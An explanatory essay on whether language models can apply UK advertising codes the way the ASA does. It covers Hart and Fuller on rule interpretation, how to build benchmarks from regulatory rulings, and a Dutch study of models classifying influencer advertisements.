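# Can language models apply written conduct codes the way human regulators interpret them?

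## What an advertising code asks of the person who applies it

Advertisers in the United Kingdom have to follow written codes of conduct, and a regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), decides whether an advertisement breaks them. Much of that work is comparing advertisements with individual rules. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can attempt the same task on thousands of advertisements in minutes, and the ASA has begun to use them for it. How useful they are depends on whether they would reach the same verdicts as the regulator.

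The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), which describes a trial of a language model on alcohol advertising, includes a mock-up of an advertisement for an alcoholic drink, based on a real one, with the phrase "Gentle on the Waistline". The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the rules, lets drinks companies give facts about what is in the can but forbids "any health, fitness or weight-control claims". The model flagged the advertisement because the phrase implied a benefit for weight control, and the ASA's alcohol specialists agreed. That decision depends on a wide reading of the ban, which covers anything that leads people to believe the drink will help them stay slim, as the phrase plainly does. A narrow reading would allow the phrase, because it doesn't contain the words "health" or "weight", a figure, or a promise that anyone will get thinner.

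This counts only slightly in the model's favour, because the regulator had recently decided a nearly identical case. In October 2024, a bus poster for Prime Time Lager read "NEXT LEVEL TASTE, EASY ON THE WAIST". In April 2025, the ASA ruled in *The Innovative Brewing Company Ltd* that the line was a forbidden health claim, because consumers would probably take it to mean that the beer could help them lose weight or keep it off. A model could get "Gentle on the Waistline" right because it understood the purpose of the ban or because the phrase resembles others that regulators have condemned, and one correct verdict doesn't show which.

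### Who writes the Code and who decides cases

CAP, a self-regulatory body, writes the CAP Code for non-broadcast advertising in the UK, and the ASA applies it. The Code covers, among other things, posters, print, cinema, paid-for advertising online and companies' promotion of their goods on their own websites. Television and radio have a separate code. In December 2026, *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules* (Young, 2026) reported a High Court judgment that CAP had no power to judge advertisements itself and have them pulled from Facebook. CAP also publishes guidance on what its rules mean, but this does not bind the ASA. The authoritative human reading of the Code is therefore found in the ASA's decisions.

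Those decisions follow a long sifting process, set out in the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*. A member of the public, a competitor or an interested organisation complains, usually within three months of the advertisement's last appearance. The ASA can also raise a challenge on its own initiative, as it did in *DrinkWell Beverages Ltd*, a case about an online drinks retailer that promised "Guilt-Free Wine & Beer". The Grocer reported that the regulator's AI monitoring system had flagged the advertisement.

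ASA staff then sort the complaints. They close a complaint if it falls outside the Code's scope, if the advertisement does not seem to break the Code, or if action would be disproportionate. They may write to the advertiser with advice about a minor breach. They investigate many other cases informally. In these cases, the advertiser promises to amend or withdraw the advertisement, the ASA publishes the advertiser's name, and the case ends without a ruling.

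Only a formal investigation leads to a ruling, which is a published decision with reasons. Staff ask the advertiser for a written response and evidence, then draft a recommendation to uphold the complaint, uphold it in part or not uphold it. "Upheld" means the advertisement broke the Code. The advertiser and the complainant comment on the draft, which then goes to the ASA Council, a 12-person jury. Two-thirds of its members have no background in advertising. The Council holds no oral hearings. It can accept the recommendation, decide differently or ask for more investigation. The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 days of the decision and keeps it online for five years.

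An advertiser or complainant who disagrees with the Council's decision has 21 days to ask an Independent Reviewer to take up the case. The request must be based on either relevant new evidence that nobody could reasonably have supplied earlier or a substantial flaw in the decision or the process. The Reviewer can send the case back to the Council with a recommendation, but the Council does not have to follow it.

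Very few complaints lead to a published ruling. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* says the regulator resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements that year. Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025) counted 71 published rulings in the three months to mid-November, 94% of them upheld in full.

### The letter, the spirit and the overall impression

Rule 1.2 of the CAP Code is an express instruction about how literally to take the Code: "Marketing communications must reflect the spirit, not merely the letter, of the Code." CAP repeats the point at the head of the alcohol section. The word "merely" implies that advertisers must follow both, so the rule mainly serves to close gaps. CAP's *Scope of the Code* (2010) gives an example. Companies may display old advertisements on their own websites as "heritage advertising", outside the Code's reach, provided these are not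 part of their current promotional strategy. If a company uses that exemption to display an advertisement that the ASA has recently ruled against, the ASA may invoke rule 1.2 and apply the Code to it.

A second instruction is that the ASA judges compliance by an advertisement's probable impact, "taken as a whole and in context", which includes the medium, the audience and the kind of product. In its section on misleading advertising, CAP adds that the ASA will rule on the likely effect on consumers, not on what the marketer intended. For example, a company called Lowcal maintained that its name was a play on "local", but the ASA thought people would read it as "low calorie", a claim that alcohol advertisers may not make, and upheld the complaint. CAP's *Alcohol* guidance on health and diet claims now lists the case as a warning.

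The ASA's 2021 ruling *Brewdog plc* shows how an advertisement can convey the opposite of what it literally states. An Instagram post for an alcoholic seltzer read "DUE TO ADVERTISING REGULATIONS WE CANNOT CLAIM THIS DRINK IS HEALTHY", and smaller text told anyone who wanted a health drink to look elsewhere. The ASA held that consumers would take this apparent denial to mean that the drink was healthy and that the rules prevented the company from telling them. BrewDog accepted that it had broken the Code, so nobody argued the other side. The ASA also found that "only 90 calories per can" broke the rule because "only" suggested a nutritional benefit, whereas "90 calories per can" would have been a permissible statement of fact.

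These decisions are closer to the Code's text than they may seem. Its definition of a health claim, which the ASA cites in both beer company rulings, covers anything an advertisement "stated, suggested or implied" about a link between a drink and health. A strict reader with the whole Code can therefore condemn "Gentle on the Waistline" without appealing to the Code's spirit, though one with only the sentence banning health claims might well allow it.

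The person applying the code must judge what consumers will take a phrase to imply, because the text cannot settle that. The Prime Time Lager poster also carried the slogan "BEER, BUT BETTER". The ASA accepted that in some contexts this could be a remark about taste or quality, but next to claims about carbohydrates, calories and waists, it became a claim about health. Context can also make a phrase acceptable. According to CAP's guidance on the same rule, "light" may clearly refer only to flavour or colour, in which case the ban would probably not apply.

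Some parts of the Code leave much less to judgement. Lawyers distinguish rules, which name a definite trigger, from standards, which call for an evaluation. CAP calls all its numbered provisions "rules", but Rule 18.15 contains a rule in the lawyers' sense, because it bars alcohol advertising from any medium whose audience is more than 25% under-18s. Anyone given the audience figures will reach the same answer. Rule 18.1 is a standard. It requires alcohol advertising to be "socially responsible", which cannot be determined from a figure.

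Many provisions combine the two. Advertisements for alcohol-free beer must include a statement of alcoholic strength, which is either there or missing, but the statement must also be "prominent", and people can disagree about that. Similarly, the ban on health claims allows no exceptions, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a claim is a health claim.

### Hart and Fuller on vehicles in the park

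Legal philosophers have argued for decades over how far words alone can settle a case. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is harder to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning", or people could not use them to lay down rules. He called the debatable cases around this core a penumbra, in which the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply.

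Logic alone can't settle borderline cases, which Hart calls the penumbra, because somebody must first decide whether something counts as a vehicle. In Hart's account, that decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be. He also described the mistake made by a judge who ignores this. The judge picks out some features of a standard case, such as a car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself), and treats them as the test for every case. An electric toy car then counts as a vehicle and a bicycle does not, whatever the rule was meant to achieve. An advertising checker that looked for the word "healthy" or a calorie count would make the same mistake.

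In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply published alongside Hart's article, Lon Fuller (1958) denied that words settle even the easy cases. He argued that people know at once that the rule excludes a noisy car because the car would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that purpose was quiet or safety. He then imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck challenged the idea that language by itself fixes a core, and that Fuller would have largely accepted the penumbra.

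Fuller's other example fits advertising even better. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man falls asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another lies down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, but the statute was evidently meant to stop what the second was doing. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man and release the first while staying faithful to the law. BrewDog's post resembles the second man's conduct, since it did what the ban exists to prevent without explicitly making the forbidden claim. Labelling a beer "light" because of its colour resembles the first man's.

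There is a serious case for staying close to a rule's words, because people need to know in advance what it forbids. Fuller took Hart to fear that interpretation would become uncertain and subjective if meaning shifted with every context. Hart noted a view that in a criminal statute it is fairer to give words the meaning an ordinary person would first think of. This case is weaker for the CAP Code, which does not have the force of law and which CAP says the ASA will interpret flexibly. Under Rule 1.2, literal compliance may not be enough. On this point the Code is closer to Fuller's view than to Hart's, although a provision such as the 25% audience limit works much as Hart would expect.

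In an easy case, a language model that follows only a code's wording reaches the same verdict as one that follows its purpose. A high score on easy cases therefore doesn't show which of the two a model follows. Finding out requires cases where the wording and the purpose lead to different verdicts, and researchers have begun to build experiments around such cases.

### What a model checker does and how it can fail

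A model checker is a language model that receives a code and a case and returns a verdict with reasons. In the ASA's trial, each case was an advertisement, including its text and images. The model's instructions contained the alcohol section of the CAP Code, examples from past rulings and some of the principles that the ASA's specialists use. The model flagged the advertisements it rated more likely to break the rules and gave a rationale for each. Specialists then reviewed the flagged advertisements.

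Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that models working in this way are closely analogous to judges, because both must apply existing rules to situations the drafters did not foresee. The analogy explains why Hart and Fuller are relevant to software, but it does not extend to authority. Under the CAP Code, the ASA Council's interpretation is final, whereas a checker's verdict is only a prediction of what the Council would decide, and researchers can score it as one.

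Scoring relies mostly on three measures. Precision is the share of the checker's flags that human reviewers agree are breaches. Recall is the share of all breaches that the checker flags. Chance-corrected agreement, commonly measured with Cohen's kappa, is how much two deciders agree beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each finds a breach.

An invented example shows why Cohen's kappa is necessary. Suppose human reviewers find that 40 of 1,000 advertisements break the Code, and a checker flags 60, including 30 of those 40. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. It agrees with the reviewers on 960 advertisements, or 96%, but so would a checker that flagged nothing. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. The first checker scores about 0.58 and the one that flags nothing scores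 zero.

A checker with a respectable kappa can still fail in two ways that matter more than ordinary mistakes. First, it may miss the purpose of a rule, clearing an advertisement like BrewDog's because the words contain no forbidden claim, or condemning a harmless one because it contains the word "light". Second, it may pass text that satisfies only the wording of a rule. Suppose an advertiser adds "this is not a health drink" to a post that still leaves readers thinking the drink is good for them. The verdict should stay the same because the impression on consumers has not changed. If the checker now passes the post, the advertiser can use the same sentence to get the next campaign approved.

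## Turning regulators' rulings into a test set

To measure how often a checker makes these mistakes, researchers need advertisements with known verdicts. The ASA's published rulings are the obvious source, and part of the SafetyVisionBench benchmark already comes from them. But each ruling is written to explain a decision, so its text reveals the verdict in several places. The advertisements that reach a ruling are also a small and unusual sample.

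### From a ruling to a test case

The first step is to collect every ruling from a chosen period, including the dull ones, and save a full copy of each, because the ASA takes rulings down after five years and occasionally rewrites them. For example, its *ZOE Ltd* ruling, about a food supplement called Daily30+, replaced one from 21 May 2025 and reached the same verdict for different reasons.

Zoe's Facebook advertisement in September 2024 called the product a "plant-based wholefood supplement" and said it contained chicory inulin, a plant fibre. It also carried an endorsement from the television investor Steven Bartlett: "No ultra-processed pills, no shakes, just real food". A professor of nutrition and food science complained that this misleadingly implied that the product had no ultra-processed ingredients. The ASA upheld the complaint.

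The next step is to separate what the model may see from what would tell it the answer.

| Part of the ruling | What it reveals | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A note that "the decision to uphold the complaint remains" | Remove it |
| Description of the advertisement | No verdict, though the words are partly the ASA's | Keep it, with the original image if possible |
| Issue | Which claim the complainant attacked, and why | Run the test with it and without it |
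| Advertiser's response | Facts and arguments, sometimes with an apology | Keep the facts and arguments, remove any concession |
| Assessment | The word "Upheld", the reasoning and the rules breached | Remove it and take the label from it |
| Closing instruction | In the first ruling, "We told Zoe Ltd not to make claims" of this kind | Remove it |

Showing the model the complaint gives it a strong hint, because it then only has to judge one accusation. If it sees only the advertisement, it has to find the problem itself, as it would when monitoring advertisements at scale. These are different tasks, so they should be scored separately.

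Advertisers' responses can also reveal the verdict, though less obviously. In the ASA's *Mark Anthony Brands (UK) Ltd* ruling, about the drink White Claw, the company said it had removed a collection of Instagram posts and would retrain its social media team. A reader can guess the verdict from that. In the DrinkWell case, the ASA said midway through its assessment that it welcomed the company's willingness to remove the advertisement. If the test set includes sentences like these, a model can score well by noticing which advertisers sound apologetic.

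Deciding which facts to give the model is harder. Asian Trader's *ASA bans Zoe supplement ad misleading processing claim* reports that the first ruling relied on how manufacturers make two ingredients, chicory root inulin and nutritional yeast flakes, using methods such as filtration and enzymatic hydrolysis. The advertisement doesn't provide this information, so a model without it has to guess, but a note about only those two ingredients would hint at the outcome. The fairest input is probably the full ingredient list, with a neutral line on how each ingredient is made. It should also include Zoe's best point, that the supplement as a whole was not an ultra-processed food under the scientific definitions. FoodNavigator's *Have processed ingredients unravelled Zoe's 'wholefood' image?* (2025) reports that the ASA accepted this point.

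The label should give a verdict on each rule as well as on the advertisement. In the first Zoe ruling, the ASA found breaches of rules 3.1, on misleading advertising, and 3.7, on evidence for claims. In the DrinkWell case, it held that the company had broken rule 18.9 by presenting full alcoholic strength as a selling point, and dealt with its nutrition claims separately. A checker that objected only to the nutrition claims would get the overall verdict right but miss the breach of rule 18.9.

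A regulator can also reach opposite verdicts on the same advertisement under different codes. *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020) examined 16 complaints to that country's advertising regulator. Three succeeded under the general advertising code but failed under the children's code. In one case, the regulator ruled that a bus-shelter advertisement showing biscuits in a child's lunchbox was socially irresponsible but was not "targeting children".

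Each case also needs a date and the version of the code that applied, because a model given today's code with an old case may disagree with the regulator even if it reads the text correctly. In its *Viridian International Ltd* ruling, about another supplement company, the ASA explains that it applied the wording in force before 7 April 2025 because the complaint arrived before that date. The date of the complaint therefore matters more here than the date of the ruling. Zoe's advertisement appeared in September 2024 and complaints usually have to arrive within three months, so the older wording almost certainly applies to its case too, even though the current ruling dates from 2026. Some changes to the rules are much larger, such as the restrictions on advertising less healthy food that began in January 2026, or CAP's tightening of its gambling rule.

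### Checking whether the model already knows the answer

Language models learn from web text, which may include the rulings themselves and news reports about them. The usual precaution is to test a model only on verdicts that became public after its training data ends. This can fail when a ruling is later replaced, as in the Zoe case. LBC's *Zoe supplement ad banned over ultra-processed claims* (2025) reported the first verdict four minutes after midnight on the day of publication, and the trade press followed. NutraIngredients' *Zoe fails to overturn ASA ruling on gut supplement ad* (2026) reported the replacement in March 2026. A researcher who used the replacement's date would treat the case as new to a model whose training data ended in December 2025, although the verdict had already been public for seven months. The right date to use is the day the outcome first became public.

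A strict split by date leaves few cases. The ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* reports 298 rulings after formal investigations in 2025, up from 280 the year before. *ASA monthly insights April 2026* (Mason, 2026) reports 30 for that month. Six months at the 2025 rate would give about 150 rulings, perhaps 15 of them clearing the advertisement. One mistake on those 15 would change the checker's score on cleared advertisements by nearly seven percentage points.

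A ruling's date alone doesn't show whether a model was trained on it, because developers may add newer text after the main round of training. Researchers have to turn off web search during the test so the model can't look up the ruling. They can then give the model only the advertiser's name and the month and ask what the regulator decided, or supply the first half of the ruling and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. A better test changes the names and incidental details but keeps the claims and the evidence. If a model rules against Zoe's advertisement but clears the same claims for an invented supplement, it has probably memorized the case.

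Passing these checks doesn't prove that the model never saw the ruling, so it's also worth comparing its accuracy on verdicts from before and after its training cutoff. A drop after the cutoff could also come from new rules or a different mix of cases.

### Which advertisements get a ruling

The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* shows that the regulator closed 22,220 of the 25,397 cases it resolved that year, or 87%, without investigating them. It settled 2,794 informally and investigated 383 formally. It upheld 279 of the formal cases at least in part, did not uphold 30, and recorded 74 as withdrawn.

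The ASA publishes little more than the advertisers' names for its informal cases, so researchers have neither the advertisements nor the reasoning. These cases would otherwise be useful, because the ASA recorded 2,728 of them as upheld or ending in action, nearly ten times the number of upheld formal cases. Researchers can't treat the 22,220 uninvestigated cases as acceptable advertisements either, because the ASA also closes cases that are out of scope or too minor to pursue.

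Some of the excluded cases would be especially hard for a checker. In 2025, a complainant objected to a Telegraph poster that asked whether athletes "born as men" should be "muscling in on women's sport". The ASA's *2025 Independent Reviewer's report* says the Council acknowledged that the poster would have caused serious offence, weighed that against freedom of expression, and decided not to investigate further. A test set made only of upheld and not-upheld rulings would leave out this difficult judgement in the advertiser's favour.

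The ASA upheld 90% of the formal cases that ended in a decision, so a checker that always found a breach would be 90% accurate on them. Breaches are much rarer in ordinary advertising. In its alcohol trial, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 online advertisements, and ASA and CAP report that 96% appeared to comply with the rules.

A checker's precision depends heavily on the share of breaches among the advertisements it is tested on. Suppose a checker catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable advertisements. On the 309 formal decisions from 2025, it would flag about 251 real breaches and three acceptable advertisements, a precision of 99%. On 1,000 ordinary advertisements containing 40 breaches, it would flag 36 real breaches and 96 acceptable advertisements, a precision of 27%. Precision measured on rulings is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a regulator's staff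 would have to read.

The imbalance varies between regulators. Ireland's complaints council upheld complaints against 53 of the 63 advertisements (84%) it considered in 2025, Adworld reported. According to the *ASA 2024 Annual Report*, the board of New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority reviewed 100 advertisements and asked for 62% to be removed or amended. New rules can also produce more cleared cases. The UK ASA's first rulings on less healthy food cleared four of six brands, according to Lewis Silkin's *Less healthy food ads* (2026). Researchers who need cleared cases could borrow them from other countries, but they would then be testing the model on a different code.

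The ASA increasingly looks for breaches itself, so rulings don't always start with a complaint. In 2012, it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025, it was spending 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints. The AI monitoring system that flagged DrinkWell's advertisement is part of this change. Breaches that the system overlooks are less likely to become rulings, so if a model misses the same kinds, testing it on rulings will overstate the share of breaches it finds.

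The ASA's monitoring samples don't fully solve this. For the ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), a model found 4,841 advertisements containing faces, and the ASA rated 90.6% of them unlikely to break the Code. But its specialists reviewed only the ads in which the model flagged someone as possibly under 30, so they would have missed a 22-year-old whom the model mistook for a 35-year-old.

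Cases can also be missing from the test set because complaints got lost before a ruling. For *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* (2026), Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein posed as members of the public and sent 11 complaints about nine advertisements to four bodies, deliberately sending a few to the wrong one. Delays and wrong referrals were common. Judging from a public health standpoint, they found that nine of the complaints did not receive a satisfactory procedural response and that none had a satisfactory outcome on the substance.

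### Verdicts that depend on outside evidence

Many rulings depend on information that isn't in the advertisement. KFC faced 28 complaints about five advertisements under the new food rules. Its defence, Lewis Silkin reports, was that none of the products shown counted as high in fat, salt or sugar. A model can't tell whether that is true from footage of chicken frying in oil. Part of the ASA's *Au Vodka Ltd* ruling concerned the rule against using media with too many under-18s in the audience, and the ASA expected the company to show what it had done to keep children from seeing the posts. The evidence can also be a physical object. In *2023 Independent Reviewers report*, Phillips recalls a television advertisement for a "gold coin". The advertiser sent him one, and it was so thin that it bent easily.

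Other rulings depend almost entirely on what the advertisement means. In a 2026 case about a Valentine's Day alcohol promotion, the advertiser argued that its line was an obvious joke. The ASA upheld the challenge under the rule against implying that drink might take priority in life or overcome loneliness. A model given the images, the words and the Code would have most of the information that the Council used.

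Researchers should label these two kinds of case separately and report a score for each. Otherwise, a model may score poorly only because it lacked a nutrition table, or score well because it guessed "upheld" whenever evidence was missing. That guess would often be right, because the Code expects advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. The problem affects a large part of the ASA's work, since misleading advertising made up 70% of the issues in the non-broadcast cases it resolved in 2025.

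### How often the Independent Reviewer changes a ruling

A test set built from rulings also includes any mistakes the regulator made. The Independent Reviewer provides the closest thing to a second opinion on the ASA Council's rulings, but rarely changes the result. The Reviewer sent back to the Council 7 of the 33 requests received in 2023, 3 of 18 in 2024 and 3 of 16 in 2025. The Reviewer's annual tables record no reversed decisions for those years, although two of the 2025 cases were still open and the tables don't always show how a reopened investigation ended.

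There were more corrections in earlier years. In 2018, by the ASA's count, the Reviewer recommended correcting 12 formal rulings, or 2.4% of the year's total. The ASA's *Review of 2019 Independent Reviews* lists six recommendations from 29 reviews. By then, those recommendations had led to one reversal, one deleted decision and one change of wording.

These figures don't measure how often rulings are wrong, because only dissatisfied parties ask for a review and the Reviewer applies the test a court would use, whether the ruling was "irrational or indefensible". Rachel Childs, who held the post temporarily in 2025, wrote that her job was not to replace the judgement of the Council's 12 members with her own. Few rulings fail that test, but a second panel could still have decided many of them differently. In the ASA's *2024 Independent Reviewer's report*, Hayden Phillips suggested that requests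 fell because rulings had improved and the ASA had become more selective about what it investigated.

The Zoe ruling was one of those that Childs sent back. She found it substantially flawed because it described the average consumer's understanding poorly and didn't properly explain how the advertisement would mislead anyone. The Council investigated again, kept the verdict and based its new reasoning on what "a significant minority of consumers" would expect. In a test set, then, verdicts may be more stable than the reasoning behind them. Marking a model's explanation against the 2025 text would reward it for matching an argument that the ASA has since replaced.

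### Two Australian panels and their different verdicts

In Australia, two panels have judged alcohol advertising over the same years. The drinks industry funds the Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code (ABAC) scheme, and in March 2012 two health organisations in Western Australia launched a rival, the Alcohol Advertising Review Board. Martino, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*, report that the Review Board upheld 68% of the complaints it received in its first year, compared with 7% of those ABAC considered.

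The 7% figure matches ABAC's own numbers only as a share of complaints received. According to the ABAC Scheme's *Information paper to support the Inquiry into strategies to reduce alcohol abuse* (2013), it received 98 complaints in 2012, considered 47, made 36 determinations and upheld seven. That is 7% of the complaints received, but 15% of those considered and 19% of the determinations. The 68% also seems to be a share of complaints received. AdNews' *Alcohol review board's first report has zero credibility* reports that the Review Board received 63 complaints in its first three months, decided 44 and upheld 42 at least in part, which is 67% of the complaints but 95% of the decisions.

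*Developing an alternative alcohol advertising complaint review system* (Pierce, Stafford and Daube, 2017) allows a fairer comparison over about four years. All three authors helped develop and implement the Review Board.

| | Review Board, March 2012 to March 2016 | ABAC, 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 768 | 507 |
| Determinations | 509 | 128 |
| Upheld at least in part | 483 (95%) | 26 (20%) |

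The gap is wider on this count, at 75 percentage points instead of 61, but the panels were applying different codes. The Review Board took its content rules from existing codes in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and Canada, then added rules on where advertisements could appear, including on public transport and through sponsorship. ABAC's code dealt with content and protected children and adolescents up to 17, whereas the Review Board counted anyone under 25 as a young person. A beer poster on a bus could therefore break the Review Board's code and comply with ABAC's, even if both panels agreed about its content.

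The panels and their caseloads also differed. ABAC's three adjudicators were a lawyer, a health academic and someone with marketing or media experience. The Review Board drew three volunteers at a time from a pool of more than 100, and barred anyone employed or funded by the alcohol industry. The big drinks companies refused to take part, so the board often heard only one side. Its steering committee could submit complaints, and the board's aims included exposing weaknesses in self-regulation. Mumbrella's *Self-appointed alcohol ad watchdog upholds 9 in 10 cases* reports that the national advertisers' association accused the board of generating complaints artificially.

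For these reasons, the gap is poor evidence of how often two fair-minded panels would disagree about one advertisement under one rule. The rules vary less in a smaller British example. The Institute of Alcohol Studies describes a group of young people who reviewed alcohol advertising against the ASA's principles and made 13 complaints. The ASA upheld three and rejected seven. The group presumably complained only about advertisements it thought broke the rules, so in most of the decided cases the ASA read the rules more leniently than the young people did.

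ABAC looks stricter when compared with the general public. Advertising Council Australia's *Alcohol advertising in line with community standards* (2017) describes a survey of 1,225 people about 12 advertisements, seven of which ABAC had ruled against. Most respondents found only one unacceptable. The industry took this as proof of high standards, though finding an advertisement acceptable differs from finding that it complies with a code. ABAC's own record has also changed over time. According to Mumbrella's *Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code reports another record breaking year*, it upheld 80 of 153 determinations in 2021, or 52%.

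### Health experts and students rate beer advertisements

Thomas Babor and colleagues, who study alcohol and public health in the United States, instead asked many people to judge the same advertisements. Medical Xpress' *Beer-industry advertising guidelines* (2013) reports that they chose six alcohol advertisements that seemed likely to break the US Beer Institute's voluntary code. The 286 raters, some of them health professionals and some college students, judged features such as whether the actors looked under 21, how much drinking the scene suggested, and whether it linked beer to social success. They rated the advertisements twice, a month apart, and the researchers told them how others had answered.

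Both groups found violations, though the students found more. The health professionals were more cautious and less swayed by the feedback. As few as 15 raters could produce consistent estimates. By contrast, David Jernigan, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins who commented on the work, said the Beer Institute's review board had never found any advertisement in breach.

The researchers picked the six advertisements because they looked bad, so the result can't show how common violations are. The board's record also covers its whole caseload, not decisions on those six. The finding about the students is more useful for building a test. Babor and Jernigan thought that older experts were worse at spotting humour and sexual suggestion aimed at the young. If a rule is about appeal to young people, specialists may agree closely with one another and still misjudge whether an advertisement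 appeals to them.

### What a ruling can stand for

An upheld ruling shows how one institution, with a particular membership and procedure, read its own code on the evidence it had. In 2012, ABAC's panel upheld complaints about an alcoholic drink called Skinnygirl for its appeal to adolescents, although the supplier produced data showing that over 93% of buyers were older than 25. The panel replied that it was sometimes drawing conclusions on which "persons of good faith might disagree", but that forming a view was its job. A model that cleared Skinnygirl would have failed to match ABAC's ruling, but its judgment of the drink might still have been correct.

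This may not matter for a checker used by the regulator. The ASA's staff want to know which advertisements the Council would rule against, and so does a drinks company checking a poster before printing it. Neither has much use for the opinion of a health charity or a survey majority. The CAP Code makes the Council's interpretation final, so any departure from it by the checker is an error, even a well-reasoned one.

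That argument is sound for those users, but it doesn't support a researcher's claim that a model understands what makes advertising harmful, because the Review Board or Babor's students might have supplied different labels. Even the ASA can't get an exact match from published rulings alone, because they include only about 30 cleared cases a year. Its specialists would need to label a random sample of ordinary advertisements, including ones that no model had flagged.

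## What to give the model: rule text, guidance and past cases

Once the test cases are ready, a tester has to decide what to give the model with each advertisement. The options are the rule's text alone, the text with official explanations, past rulings as examples, or the rule broken into yes-or-no conditions. A tester can also combine these, as the ASA did in its alcohol trial.

The table below puts the ban on health claims for alcohol into each form. The rule is paraphrased and the conditions are invented for illustration.

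| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Rule text alone | Advertisements may give facts about what a drink contains but must not make health, fitness or weight-control claims. |
| Text with explanations | The same, plus the Code's definition (a health claim is anything "stated, suggested or implied" about a link between the drink and health) and CAP's advice that "light" may simply describe flavour or colour. |
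| Past rulings | "Easy on the waist": breach. "Only 90 calories per can": breach. "90 calories per can": acceptable. |
| Conditions | It is a breach if (1) the advertisement is for an alcoholic drink, and (2) its words or pictures state, suggest or imply a benefit for health, fitness or weight. A bare fact about the contents does not satisfy (2). |

The rule text alone is short and authoritative, and there is nothing else to keep up to date. Adding the definition rules out the narrow reading that would allow "Gentle on the Waistline". Guidance adds examples but isn't binding. Past rulings show how the Council applied the rule to real wording, but the "waist" ruling almost gives away the answer. If the rule is written as conditions, a reviewer can see which step went wrong, but the model still has to decide condition 2, which is the question that made the case difficult.

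### Three amounts of legal text in a Dutch study

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving models more legal text helps. The researchers used 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers on a Dutch register: 592 properly disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden advertisements and 424 ordinary posts. They deleted labels such as "#ad", so the models had to rely on the rest of the text. Two experts had sorted the undisclosed posts into hidden advertisements and ordinary posts, and a third decided whenever they disagreed or were unsure.

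Each model had to write out legal reasoning and then classify the post as an advertisement or not. One prompt included only the names of two Dutch advertising codes, another included their full text, and a third added the official explanatory notes. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. For example, a checker with 50% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 0.60.

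| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all posts | Gemini, 95 ambiguous posts | GPT-5 nano, all posts | GPT-5 nano, 95 ambiguous posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the codes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Full text | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Text and explanations | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The best score, 0.93, is less impressive given that calling every post an advertisement would have scored 0.77. A simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.88. A third model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored slightly below the classifier, at 0.85 to 0.87.

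Scores fell by more than 10 points on the ambiguous posts, those on which the first two experts had disagreed or been unsure. The simple classifier's score fell much further, to 0.57. Supplying the code gave no consistent gain. It helped Gemini a little on the ambiguous posts and made GPT-5 nano worse. With the full text and notes, GPT-5 nano caught 76% of the hidden advertisements, down from 87% with the names alone. Perhaps the extra conditions in the code gave the model more grounds for not flagging a post, but the study didn't test this.

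The code did improve the explanations. Two research assistants with legal knowledge marked 420 of them for seven kinds of error:

| Error | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| No legal citation | 28.57% |
| Unclear citation | 20.71% |
| Wrong interpretation of a cited provision | 8.57% |
| Mistaken cue, such as taking a tagged friend for an advertiser | 7.38% |
| Invented citation | 2.62% |
| Invented content, such as a brand the post never mentioned | 2.38% |
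| Reasoning that contradicts the verdict | 0.24% |

About 112 of the 120 explanations without a citation came from the prompt that gave only the codes' names. When the prompt included the codes' text, the models nearly always cited something, and the assistants' average helpfulness rating rose from about 3.3 out of 5 to between 4.1 and 4.4. Unclear citations remained common for GPT-5 nano, at 31% with the full text and notes. These rates are approximate, because the two assistants' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.37 on the posts they both marked.

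A senior legal scholar, one of the study's authors, also read four explanations of two posts, which the models had written with the full text and notes. The scholar compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". Dutch law students would start with the code's definition of advertising and work through its conditions. The models mentioned the definition but didn't work through it systematically. They also cited irrelevant articles and made logical jumps. Four explanations are too few to estimate how common these flaws are, but the scholar found problems that the helpfulness scores didn't capture.

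### Did the models apply the code?

Gui and colleagues infer that the models mostly recognised the style of advertising rather than applying the code. The results fit that view, since giving the models only the names of the codes worked about as well as giving them the full text, and counting words worked nearly as well as either.

The experiment can't establish it, though. The models only had to identify advertisements, which most Instagram users can do without reading a code. The text might matter much more for deciding whether an advertisement broke a rule. The models may also have learned the Dutch codes in training, in which case giving only the names withheld very little. All three were small, cheap models, and larger ones may make better use of a long legal text.

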